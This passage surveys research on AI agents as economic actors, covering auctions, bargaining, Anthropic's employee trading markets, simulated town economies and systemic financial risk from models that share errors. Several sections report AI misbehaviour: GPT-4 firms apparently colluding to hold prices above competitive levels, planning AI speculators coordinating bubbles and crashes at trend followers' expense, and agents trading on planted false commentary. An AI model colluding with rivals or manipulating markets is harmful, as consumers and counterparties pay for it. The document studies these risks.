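The auction still paired the right traders. For Opus and Grok, the pairs would have realised over 99% of the possible gains if they had all traded. But with full information, sellers asked for more and buyers usually offered less, so many pairs failed to agree. All six combinations of different models that the researchers tested also did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

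Two traders can miss a deal that would benefit both, because more than one price can be an equilibrium. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and it costs the seller 40. If both name 70, neither gains by changing its price alone, because a less generous price would prevent the trade and a more generous one would worsen its own deal. The same is true if both name 45 or both name 95, so all three outcomes are Nash equilibria. But if each knows the other's limit, the buyer may aim for 45 and the seller for 95, and then they don't trade. An economist who assumed that traders would coordinate on one of the equilibria would overlook these lost trades.

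The example also suggests that the danger is greater when there is more to divide, and the experimental results support this. In markets where even the last worthwhile trade had a wide margin, full information reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models.

Economists have long known that information can be harmful in this way. Erdogan and colleagues explain that a person who decides alone can't lose from extra information, because they can always ignore it, but in a market others respond to it too. Hiding information isn't always better, though. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that a buyer and seller who don't know how much the other values the good may fail to make a worthwhile trade.

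### Bargaining over one item

In another experiment, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for one item. If only two messages are allowed, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. The second agent gets nothing if it refuses, so in equilibrium it should accept any gain, however small, and the first agent should get almost all of the gain from the trade.

GPT-5.1 came very close to this when agents had full information. In completed deals, its sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. When agents knew only that some price would benefit both sides, sellers got 68.8% and 27.4%, respectively.

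With six messages, the agent that starts also makes the last offer, so the theory still predicts that it will get almost all the gains. Grok 4.7 roughly followed this prediction. Its sellers got 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they didn't, while GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% and 32.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains much more evenly. Its balance score averaged 0.92, on a scale where an even split scores 1 and a split of about 64 to 36 scores 0.92. Equilibrium theory predicted the short negotiations well but many of the longer ones badly.

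In a third experiment, agents swap goods without money. Suppose A has two books and B has two records. A values a book at 1 and a record at 3, while B values a book at 3 and a record at 1.

| Swap | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One book for one record | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two books for two records | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One book for two records | 5 | 1 | 6 |

In one market that Erdogan and colleagues chose as an illustration, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 made these three kinds of swap. They swapped one for one when they knew only their own values, two for two when they also knew the other's ranking, and one for two when they knew the exact values. The last swap has a lower total value than the second, but it is still Pareto efficient. The failed auction trades are worse because both sides lose.

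Across 90 markets with two goods, disclosing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten goods, where good swaps are much harder to find, disclosing exact values made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol but helped the other nine models, raising GPT-5.1's gains from 63.8% to 80.4%. A market designer therefore needs to know which models will trade and how complicated their trades are before deciding how much to disclose.

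### Agents that trade for real people

In these experiments, the researchers assigned the values, but in December 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a market with real people and goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then negotiated for each of them without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

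Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku agents, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku agents. The average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

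In a competitive equilibrium, identical goods sell at one price, whoever represents the seller. But there was only one such bike, so its price depended on bargaining. Suppose the owner would accept $30 and the buyer would pay $70. A price of $38 gives the seller a fifth of the gain, while $65 gives the seller seven-eighths. Standard bargaining models can fit both prices because they include a number for each side's bargaining power. They don't specify which number to use for Opus or Haiku, but Project Deal provides some evidence on that.

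The advantage of a better model may largely disappear if everyone has one, because the two price effects nearly cancel when both sides use Opus. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but there is no sign that stronger models increased the total number of deals. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199.

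Owners may not notice when their software loses them money, which is a problem for the argument by defenders of equilibrium analysis that owners will replace such software. People with Haiku agents got worse deals than people with Opus agents but didn't seem to notice. Both groups rated their deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, after allowing for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. All of this evidence comes from volunteers at one company who were trading with colleagues.

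Agents also need to know what their owners want. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading. They also ranked ten books to test how well their agents understood their preferences. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

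Anthropic reports that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An equilibrium calculation based on people's true tastes would therefore overestimate how much they gain from the market. Economists can correct for this by modelling agents that act on slightly wrong preferences, as Liang did with AI clones. But they need an experiment like this one to measure how wrong the preferences are. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

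### Firms that choose how much to produce

Bargaining skill matters less when firms choose only their output and all sell at the same market price. Deshpande and Jacobson tested GPT-4, now an old model, in such a market. GPT-4 found its own Nash quantity in all three runs against a firm that always produced its Nash quantity, and in all three runs against a firm that played its best reply to the previous period's output.

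Two copies of GPT-4 did not reach the Nash equilibrium in any of nine runs. After 300 periods, some firms were producing about half their Nash quantity, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash price.

Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the models colluded deliberately. They point out that GPT-4 usually chose nearly the best level of investment, and that two firms playing best replies would have reached the Nash quantities in about three steps from any point in the runs. But the best investment in this market was always the largest one allowed, which is much easier to find than the best quantity when a rival keeps changing its output. Best replies would have led to equilibrium, but GPT-4 may not have known how to calculate them. It may have found the equilibrium only when its rival behaved predictably. Forcing one firm to increase its output, like the forced price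 cuts in the Q-learning experiments, would test more directly whether rivals punish cheating.

As with the pricing programs, high prices alone don't show whether the models had reached an equilibrium of the repeated game or had failed to learn.

Deshpande and Jacobson also ran markets with five firms of different sizes. When GPT-4 ran all of them, prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The four larger firms held back, while the smallest produced more than its Nash quantity and earned over twice its Nash profit. When the largest firm played best replies instead, prices fell towards the Nash level, and when the two largest did, prices almost reached it. (With the demand curve in this study, five firms that all play full best replies do converge, unlike those in the linear market of the last section.)

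A few such firms can lower the price substantially. In the linear market, where the price is 120 minus total output, the Nash price with five firms is 20. If each firm produces only 14 units, the price is 50. If one firm instead plays its best reply to the other four, it produces 32 units and the price falls to 32. If two firms do so, each produces 26 units and the price falls to 26. This removes 80% of the excess over the Nash price, even though the other three firms still produce 14 units each. In the experiment, the remaining GPT-4 firms also moved closer to their Nash quantities.

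### A town with twelve times as many tourists

The experiments so far follow one market at a time. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. The agents can work shifts, buy food, pay each other and talk. Some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The program records every payment, so the researchers can trace where money goes.

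They compared runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with runs in which six arrived every hour. Each run covered two simulated weeks, and all the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
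| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

About 50% more businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much on average. Total revenue is the number of businesses that trade times their average revenue, so it was about 4.6 times as high (1.50 × 3.07 ≈ 4.6).

Revenue rose only 4.62 times when arrivals rose 12 times because the tourists' extra spending didn't lead the town's residents to spend more. Tourists spent 87,639 rupees in the first case and 1,133,633 in the second. If all of that went to the businesses, everyone else's spending rose only from about 202,000 rupees to 203,000, and nearly all of the extra revenue was the tourists' own money. Almost none of the extra million rupees reached residents as wages, which fell from 90% of revenue to 20%.

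Regmi and colleagues contrast this with a textbook tourism economy, in which higher demand raises wages and prices. They note that higher sales don't automatically change wages or menu prices in their simulation. The textbook prediction depends on businesses running short of workers or goods. If a café can serve three times as many customers with the same staff and at the same cost per meal, wages and prices need not rise in a competitive equilibrium either.

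A sticky-price model would also predict higher revenue at unchanged prices. Economists use two main kinds of sticky-price model. In one, a firm changes its price when the gain exceeds a fixed cost of doing so, so a large rise in demand should cause many more changes. In the other, a fixed share of firms change prices each period, regardless of demand. The town looks more like the second kind, because agents repriced about 11 items when there were few tourists and 13 when there were many.

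It is less clear that the agents made the prices sticky. The researchers wrote the starting menu, and agents used the pricing tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. Only some of the 100 agents own a business, so unless they own several each, most of the 762 menus have no owner in the simulation to change them. Workers also had few chances to ask for a raise, since about 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on the number of conversations. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift fills up, but haven't tested this.

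### What the agents did with a windfall

In nine other runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees directly to each of 20 randomly chosen resident agents after the first day, and nothing to the other 80. Thirteen days later, the recipients still had 96.7% of the money. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees since the payment, compared with 1,896 for the others. The difference of 200 rupees is 4% of the gift, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers report that people typically spend 20% to 50% of such a gift.

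This difference affects how far a rise in demand spreads. If people spend a share m of any extra income, and every rupee they spend becomes someone else's income, an extra rupee eventually creates 1/(1 − m) rupees of income. That is between 1.25 and 2 rupees for the human figures but only 1.04 for these agents. Even if the businesses had passed the tourists' money on as wages, the workers would have spent little of it.

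The agents' small response over 13 days fits a standard model of patient households, which predicts that they spread a windfall over a long time. A household that spread 5,000 rupees evenly over a year would spend about 180 in 13 days, close to the 200 that the agents spent. An economist who assumed that the agents behave like typical people would have made a badly wrong prediction. The agents may not have been planning ahead, however, since an agent that ignored the money would produce a similar figure.

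### Two weeks or twenty-six

The length of a run can change what researchers conclude. After two simulated weeks, the town's distribution of wealth looked almost fixed, with a correlation of 0.964 between agents' starting and final wealth ranks, where 1 means that no agent changed rank. Regmi and colleagues then ran the town for longer with the normal number of tourists.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Correlation of wealth ranks | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the distribution |
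|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

If agents changed places at random, 80% would end up in a different fifth. Inequality fell slightly in the 26-week run and then levelled off. The researchers describe the economy as slowly equilibrating, but inequality can hold steady while agents keep changing places, as individual firms do in Hopenhayn's stationary equilibrium. The evidence for the longest period comes from a single run.

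The two-week runs already suggested that wealth ranks were changing. If the correlation were multiplied by 0.964 every two weeks, it would be 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. The actual correlations are higher, so the ranks changed more slowly than this simple extrapolation suggests. They did still change, so it would have been wrong to conclude after two weeks that the distribution was frozen.

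The same caution applies to wages and prices. Regmi and colleagues tested the extra tourists and the windfall only in two-week runs, and real cafés don't usually change their menus or raise wages that quickly either. We don't know whether the owners would have responded by the twelfth week.

We also don't know whether other models would respond in the same way, because the comparison of few and many tourists used only Qwen, with at most nine starting points. When the researchers replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, another small model, in other runs, median wealth fell by 22.9% and the share of agents that moved to a different fifth rose by 62.4%. Some of this may be due to errors in using the software, because the failure rate of economic actions more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the town's economy, but the researchers had only six matched pairs of runs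 and could have missed an effect.

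## Financial markets in which many agents share a few models

Agent-based models usually emphasize differences between participants, such as the Santa Fe traders' separate forecasting rules, but AI agents that trade or manage savings may be unusually alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that put one company's share of worldwide chatbot use at 80.5% in September 2026. If millions of investors ask the same model what to buy, they may all make the same mistake at once.

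### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose n agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is n × σ² plus n(n − 1) × rσ², because there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = (1 − r)σ²/n + rσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as agents are added, but the second stays the same. The table gives the typical size (standard deviation) of the average error, as a percentage of the typical size of one agent's error.

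| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 73% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 69% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between agents' errors matters in a large market. The 10,000 shopping agents discussed earlier typically misjudge total demand by 100 units if their errors are independent, by about 1,000 if the correlation is 0.01, and by about 6,900 if it is 0.48.

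A group of n agents with correlation r is only as good as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents. That number never exceeds 1/r, which is about two when r is 0.48.

None of this requires a simulation, but the formula leaves out prices. Agents who make the same mistake will also move the price and then react to it.

### Measuring how alike the models are

The figure of 0.48 comes from real models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between the share's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the gap explained, then compared what was left across the 21 pairs of models. The variance of a single model's remaining orders was 0.021. They estimated that averaging over any number of models could not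 bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

More capable models were more correlated with each other. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference, so an investor who switches to another company's best model may gain little independence.

The estimate may overstate how correlated the models' errors are. Two models that both respond sensibly to a price trend will look correlated, because the researchers removed only the response to the gap. They also averaged five answers per scenario, which hides some of the randomness in individual orders. On the other hand, many real investors use the same model, and copies of one model are probably more alike than two different models. The sample is also small, with seven models forming 21 pairs.

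Other evidence seems more reassuring. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports on another team's experiment, originally run on finance professionals, in which participants can follow their own private information or copy others. Language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. But agents that never copy each other can still make the same mistakes. In such an experiment, the researchers give participants their private information, whereas in a real market, agents may form their "own" views by using the same model to read the same news.

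Ross and colleagues also simulated a market to test whether similarity does harm. Copies of one language model traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When only language models traded, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

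The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, an agent that believed the commentary would value the asset at about 92 to 96 and sell. When only language models traded, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as when only random traders did.

Similar agents can therefore make a market more accurate or much less accurate, depending on whether their shared belief is true. The second result is less surprising given that the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value. Each run used copies of one model, so the simulation doesn't show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

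### The flash crash of 2010

Automated traders contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Ross and colleagues put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion and present the crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting the same way at the same time.

Later research supports a somewhat different account. US regulators traced the heaviest selling to a program selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a fund company. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within seconds, bought some of these contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

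In the 2017 study that Ross and colleagues cite, Kirilenko, Kyle and two co-authors used records of every trade in these futures. The most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The researchers concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but did add to the volatility.

The flash crash is good evidence that automated rules can interact badly, but much weaker evidence about agents that share a model, because the selling program and the high-frequency traders followed quite different rules.

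### Bubbles with one model and with two

Trading by language models can produce bubbles even without false news. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) ran markets of eight agents that all used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with different instructions. Each share paid an average dividend of $1.40 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth $1.40/0.05 = $28. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but when it started at $56, it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds.

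Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents correct low prices better than high ones. But two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic, which probably explains part of the difference. An example prompt in the paper also shows a market that began at $56 and traded at $28 one round later, so the result may not hold in every run. The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might react to events the same way, but does not test this.

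*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) compared 14 models in a market where a share was always worth 14. In a single-model market, 20 copies of one model each started with 100 in cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods. In each period, the agents submitted orders and the program chose the price at which the most shares would trade. The researchers measured mispricing as the average squared difference between the price and 14. The square root of this average gives a typical difference.

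| Model | Mispricing | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 |

A market of identical agents can thus price assets almost perfectly. The result depends on which model the agents share, and models from the same developer can behave very differently. One version of Llama produced a huge bubble and a later version almost none. If everyone uses the same model, a routine update could therefore calm a market or destabilise it. Bubbles also shrank when prompts discouraged known trading biases and grew when prompts encouraged them.

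Ouyang and Sui also ran mixed markets with 12 agents from each of two models. In several, mispricing fell between the levels in the two single-model markets. For example, adding DeepSeek V3 to GPT-4o mini reduced mispricing well below the level of GPT-4o mini alone. Other mixed markets were about as mispriced as the worse of the two single-model markets. Ouyang and Sui suggest that speculative agents can draw the others into overpaying.

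The market's rules may contribute too, because agents can't sell shares they don't own. In a mixed market, the 12 more sensible agents start with a total of 48 shares, and the 12 speculative ones start with a total of 1,200 in cash, enough to buy all 48 at a price of 24. Once the sensible agents have sold all their shares, they can't push the price down. If agents could sell borrowed shares, diversity might help more.

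### Crowding and forced selling

Kohli's model deals with AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents in it are not language models. They follow rules, and Kohli sets the correlation of their views using the measurement by Ross and colleagues. In the standard version, they manage 5% of a market with 20 shares, and each day runs as follows:

1. Each agent has a view of how well every share will do. Part of the view is common to all AI providers, part is specific to the agent's provider, and part reflects the client.
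2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent adjusts the portfolio to fit its view. Clients do this more often after large price moves.
3. Every agent runs an automatic risk check. Half of them reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15%.
4. The agents' orders move prices, and the new prices affect the next day's risk checks.

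The average correlation between two agents' views is

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H],

where h is the share of a view that reflects the client, c is the share of the rest that is common to all providers, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, this is 0.49, so millions of clients have about as many independent views as two people. If countless equal providers shared the market, H would be close to zero and the number would rise only to 3.5.

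Kohli finds that replacing today's providers with ten equal ones makes no detectable difference to the large sell-offs we might expect when many agents share a few models. Kohli measures these sell-offs by the five-day fall in the whole market that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. This fall averaged 1.4% in the standard version.

The reason is that similar views mostly move money from one share to another. If every agent prefers share A to share B, they all buy A and sell B, but total demand for shares hardly changes. The whole market falls when agents cut all their holdings at once, which the risk checks in this model make them do. If a client has a volatility target of 12% and the agent's estimate of volatility rises to 24%, the agent sells half of the client's shares, whatever its view of them. Other agents see the same volatility and also sell, as the bank does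 in the leverage cycle.

| Change to the standard version | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | None detectable |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | 6% larger |
| Spread each order over five days | 24% smaller |
| Give agents different risk settings | 52% smaller |
| Different settings, slower orders and a cap on the agents' daily trading | 63% smaller |

Having several providers did reduce the market's fall when false information reached the agents of only one. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached the agents of all providers, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however many providers there were.

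Kohli also replayed real share prices with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 fall slightly shallower because they sold early and began buying back before the lowest point.

These results separate two dangers that people often confuse, but the finding that market-wide selling doesn't depend on providers follows largely from Kohli's assumptions. All agents estimate risk in the same way whichever provider they use, and providers influence only the agents' views on individual shares. If language models also decided when to reduce risk, a market with one provider might well see larger sell-offs. The model also has no investors who deliberately buy when the agents are forced to sell. The absolute figures are uncertain, because another set of runs with the standard settings gave 1.95% instead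 of 1.4%.

### What simulation added to a set of equations

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, put equations and an agent-based model side by side, which makes it possible to check what the simulation contributed. In their equations, a share φ of investors use AI, and ρ measures how much of the noise in their information is common to all of them. A price error also changes the asset's real value by a fraction β of the error, for example because a low share price makes it harder for a company to borrow. Finally, λ is how far an order moves the price. These combine into

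r = φρβ/λ, and losses in a crash are multiplied by 1/(1 − r).

The multiplier works like the one for spending in the simulated town. Each error causes a further error r times as large. (This r is not the correlation used earlier.) If r is 0.2, losses are 25% larger, and if it is 0.4, they are 67% larger. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes losses 18% to 54% larger.

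The equations also include human skill, which declines as people rely on AI. So once nearly everyone uses AI, people return to their own judgement only after pressure to conform falls below the level that first led them to use AI.

The simulation covers about 20 years and has 500 institutions, 1,000 traders who trade at random, and a market maker that sets prices. Meng and Chen report two results that the equations didn't provide.

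| Question | Equations | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What do speed bumps (rules that slow down trading) do? | Reduce risk slightly, or leave it unchanged | Increase risk, because fast AI traders withdraw and slow traders can't replace them |
| How long does it take to adopt AI and to abandon it? | Abandoning it is harder, but no times | About 8 years to adopt it, more than 15 to abandon it |

The first is the kind of result economists hope to get from simulation, because it depends on who leaves the market and who stays. But the simulation also uses a different rule for how orders move prices. In the equations, λ falls as more investors use AI, while in the simulation it rises after volatile periods. We can't tell whether the opposite answers on speed bumps come from simulating the traders or from changing this rule. Running the simulation with the rule from the equations would settle this.

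The second result quantifies what the equations had already established. The numbers are hard to interpret because AI use in the main adoption experiment reached only 40.5% by the end of the run.

Meng and Chen's equations also conflict with their explanation. They say the danger accelerates because AI makes the market less deep, but their λ falls, which means orders move the price less. Economists normally call such a market deeper.

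Meng and Chen infer their estimate of ρ, 0.60, from fund returns, so it doesn't come from AI models either. The returns of funds that mention AI in their filings differ from one another 36% less than those of other funds. Funds can also have similar returns because they track the same index or prefer the same large companies, although Meng and Chen try to rule this out.

In their model, lowering ρ reduces risk, and they recommend rules that encourage a variety of AI models. In Kohli's model, more variety among providers does not help the market as a whole. Part of the disagreement comes from the number of assets. When there is only one risky asset, agents who share a pessimistic view can only sell it, so crowding and market-wide selling are the same.

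| Study | Agents | Similarity between agents | Risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, scenarios | Seven language models | Measured | One |
| Ross and colleagues, market | Copies of one language model, with random traders | Built in by using copies | One |
| Lopez-Lira | GPT-4o with different instructions | Not measured | One |
| Ouyang and Sui | Copies of one or two language models | Built in by using copies | One |
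| Kohli | Programmed rules | Assumed, based on the scenarios of Ross and colleagues | 20 |
| Meng and Chen | Programmed rules | Assumed, based on fund returns | One |

Only the first row measures how similarly different AI models trade, and it is based on their answers to scenarios, not on trades in a real market.

### Speculators that plan

Agents can also act together because it is profitable. In earlier work by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, trading programs learned to restrain their trading and share the profits. Dou and Goldstein have since studied AI speculators that plan ahead. Goldstein (2026) contrasts the earlier programs, which only react, with programs that learn to coordinate on a whole path of prices. The latter buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then sell together, causing something like a crash.

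The model, as summarised in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, has three kinds of participant: a few well-informed speculators; trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall; and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so. Suppose a share is worth 100 and the speculators buy until it costs 110. The trend followers then buy too, pushing the price to 130. The speculators sell to them as the price falls, at an average of, say, 120, and the trend followers bear the loss when it returns to 100. The speculators can also do this in reverse, selling first and buying back after a slump.

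The best-informed traders here profit by creating a predictable boom and bust, whereas defenders of equilibrium analysis expect someone to profit by trading against it. Arbitrageurs would normally stop these traders, so the result depends on how constrained the arbitrageurs are.

It also depends on having investors who follow trends, and language models may do so. Ouyang and Sui found that just after a 1% price rise, their agents forecast a further rise of about 0.6% over the next ten periods, other things being equal, even though they had enough information to work out that the share was always worth 14. None of these studies put planning speculators and language-model investors in the same market.

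## Whether a simulation holds for real agents whose rules are unknown

The researchers who ran these simulations knew how their agents were set up, because they either wrote the agents' rules or chose the language model and its prompt. Companies that use AI agents in real markets make the same choices but publish few of them. Even if every simulated result so far is correct, therefore, none of them may apply to agents that trade with real money.

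### The case for doubt

Suppose an economist wants to simulate the language-model agent that sets prices for an online shop. Its prices depend on the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training), the operator's prompt, the agent's tools, and private data such as the shop's costs. The economist usually has none of these. The operator can also rewrite the prompt at any time, and the developer can update the model. As the two versions of Llama showed, an update can change a market completely, so a simulation that was accurate before an update could be badly wrong after it.

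Watching the market doesn't necessarily help. Two kinds of cobweb seller produced exactly the same prices, yet a tax would have affected them differently.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for a future in which AI agents can learn how people think, but people can't interpret the agents' decision rules or reliably anticipate what they will do. Engineers can record what happens inside a neural network, but they often can't use that record to explain a complex decision. Economists, by contrast, normally assume that people who know different facts still describe the world in the same terms, so one could in principle explain to the other what they know.

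Prices would be harder to interpret if traders' rules were unknown. Suppose a trader buys ten shares for every dollar by which it thinks a share is underpriced. Anyone who knows this rule and sees an order for 50 shares can work out that the trader thinks the share is worth $5 more than its price. To someone who doesn't know the rule, the same order could reflect good news or an attempt to push up the price and sell later. Brunnermeier expects AI traders to make it difficult to infer from prices the information behind them. A modeller has the same difficulty inferring the traders' rules from prices.

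Brunnermeier calls the argument speculative, concentrates on extreme scenarios so that central banks can prepare for them, and thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh its dangers. Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether people are any easier to explain than AI, or any less likely to pursue the wrong goals. Lenders already protect themselves against borrowers they don't understand by demanding collateral. This is a good reply about regulation, but it doesn't help a modeller, because collateral doesn't make the borrower more predictable. Rajan also argues that differences in how developers design and train AI systems make it harder for the systems to coordinate. Those differences also mean that a modeller learns less about other systems by testing one.

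Researchers who simulate societies with language models also tend to check their work poorly. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such simulations. Fifteen used only subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and several studies had another language model do some of the judging. A later version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026), adds that about half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but most relied on a single run.

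Larooij and Törnberg also object that many of the checks test the wrong thing. Researchers studying how a social network's algorithm affects its users often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, when they should check whether the agents share and react to posts as people do. In a market simulation, the same mistake would be to check whether a simulated shopper haggles in a natural tone but not what it pays.

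### An agent that can be copied

A modeller doesn't need to write down an agent's rule if they can run the agent. They can put the agent itself into the simulation, show it a market and record what it does, then repeat this thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which isn't possible with a person. Running a copy lets people predict many of an agent's decisions, even if Brunnermeier is right that they will never be able to explain its rule in their own terms.

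The reply applies only when the model in the simulation is also the one that will trade. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only studies that try to represent human behaviour, so the language models in them stand in for people. Such a simulation fails if the model imitates people poorly, however carefully the researchers run it, whereas a model that is itself the trader doesn't have to resemble anyone. Relying on a single run is a mistake in both cases.

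The forecasting experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows that models can imitate people's general behavior but differ from them in the details. In the cobweb-like version, people usually reached the equilibrium price within ten rounds. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25. They also ran a version that resembles a speculative market, in which higher forecasts raise the price. Both people and models tended to expect price trends to continue, but the models' forecasting rules varied less than people's.

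An economist who wants to study people should worry about that lack of variety, because shared errors don't cancel. But if a market's actual forecasters were six copies of GPT-4, the lack of variety would be a real feature of that market, and the simulation should include it.

Most real markets contain both people and AI agents, so a modeller usually needs both kinds of simulation. Running an online shop's real pricing agent is of limited use if the simulated customers buy things that no person would.

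### Running the actual agents

To run a deployed agent, a modeller needs the same version of the model, the same prompt and tools, and the agent's stored memory. For a Q-learning program, this memory includes the table of values it has learned. The modeller also needs the other participants, because an agent's decisions change the market it later responds to.

Replaying recorded situations to see whether the copy makes the same decisions as the original takes fewer resources. This works for single decisions but not for a sequence, because the recorded rivals were reacting to the original, not the copy. If the original charged 10 and the copy charges 9, the rival in the recording stays at 10, whereas a live rival might have cut its price too.

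The software that connects a model to a market can also change the model's behaviour. When Regmi and colleagues tried a second model in their simulated town, 24% of its outputs were initially unusable. Doubling the permitted length of its answers reduced this to 6%, and further changes brought it below 1%. A separate fault garbled the names of the tools the agents were trying to use, which corrupted between 16% and 35% of their actions until the researchers fixed it. The success rate had been 100% in a simplified early test with only three tools and no randomness. Researchers who test the same model as a deployed agent, but with different software, can therefore get results that don't apply to that agent.

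A modeller can also miss behaviour that is rare in each agent but frequent across a large market. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous offer once in every 1,000 decisions on average. A modeller who records 1,000 independent decisions has a 37% chance of seeing no such offer, and needs to record about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If copies of the agent make 100,000 decisions a day in a market, they would make about 100 such offers a day.

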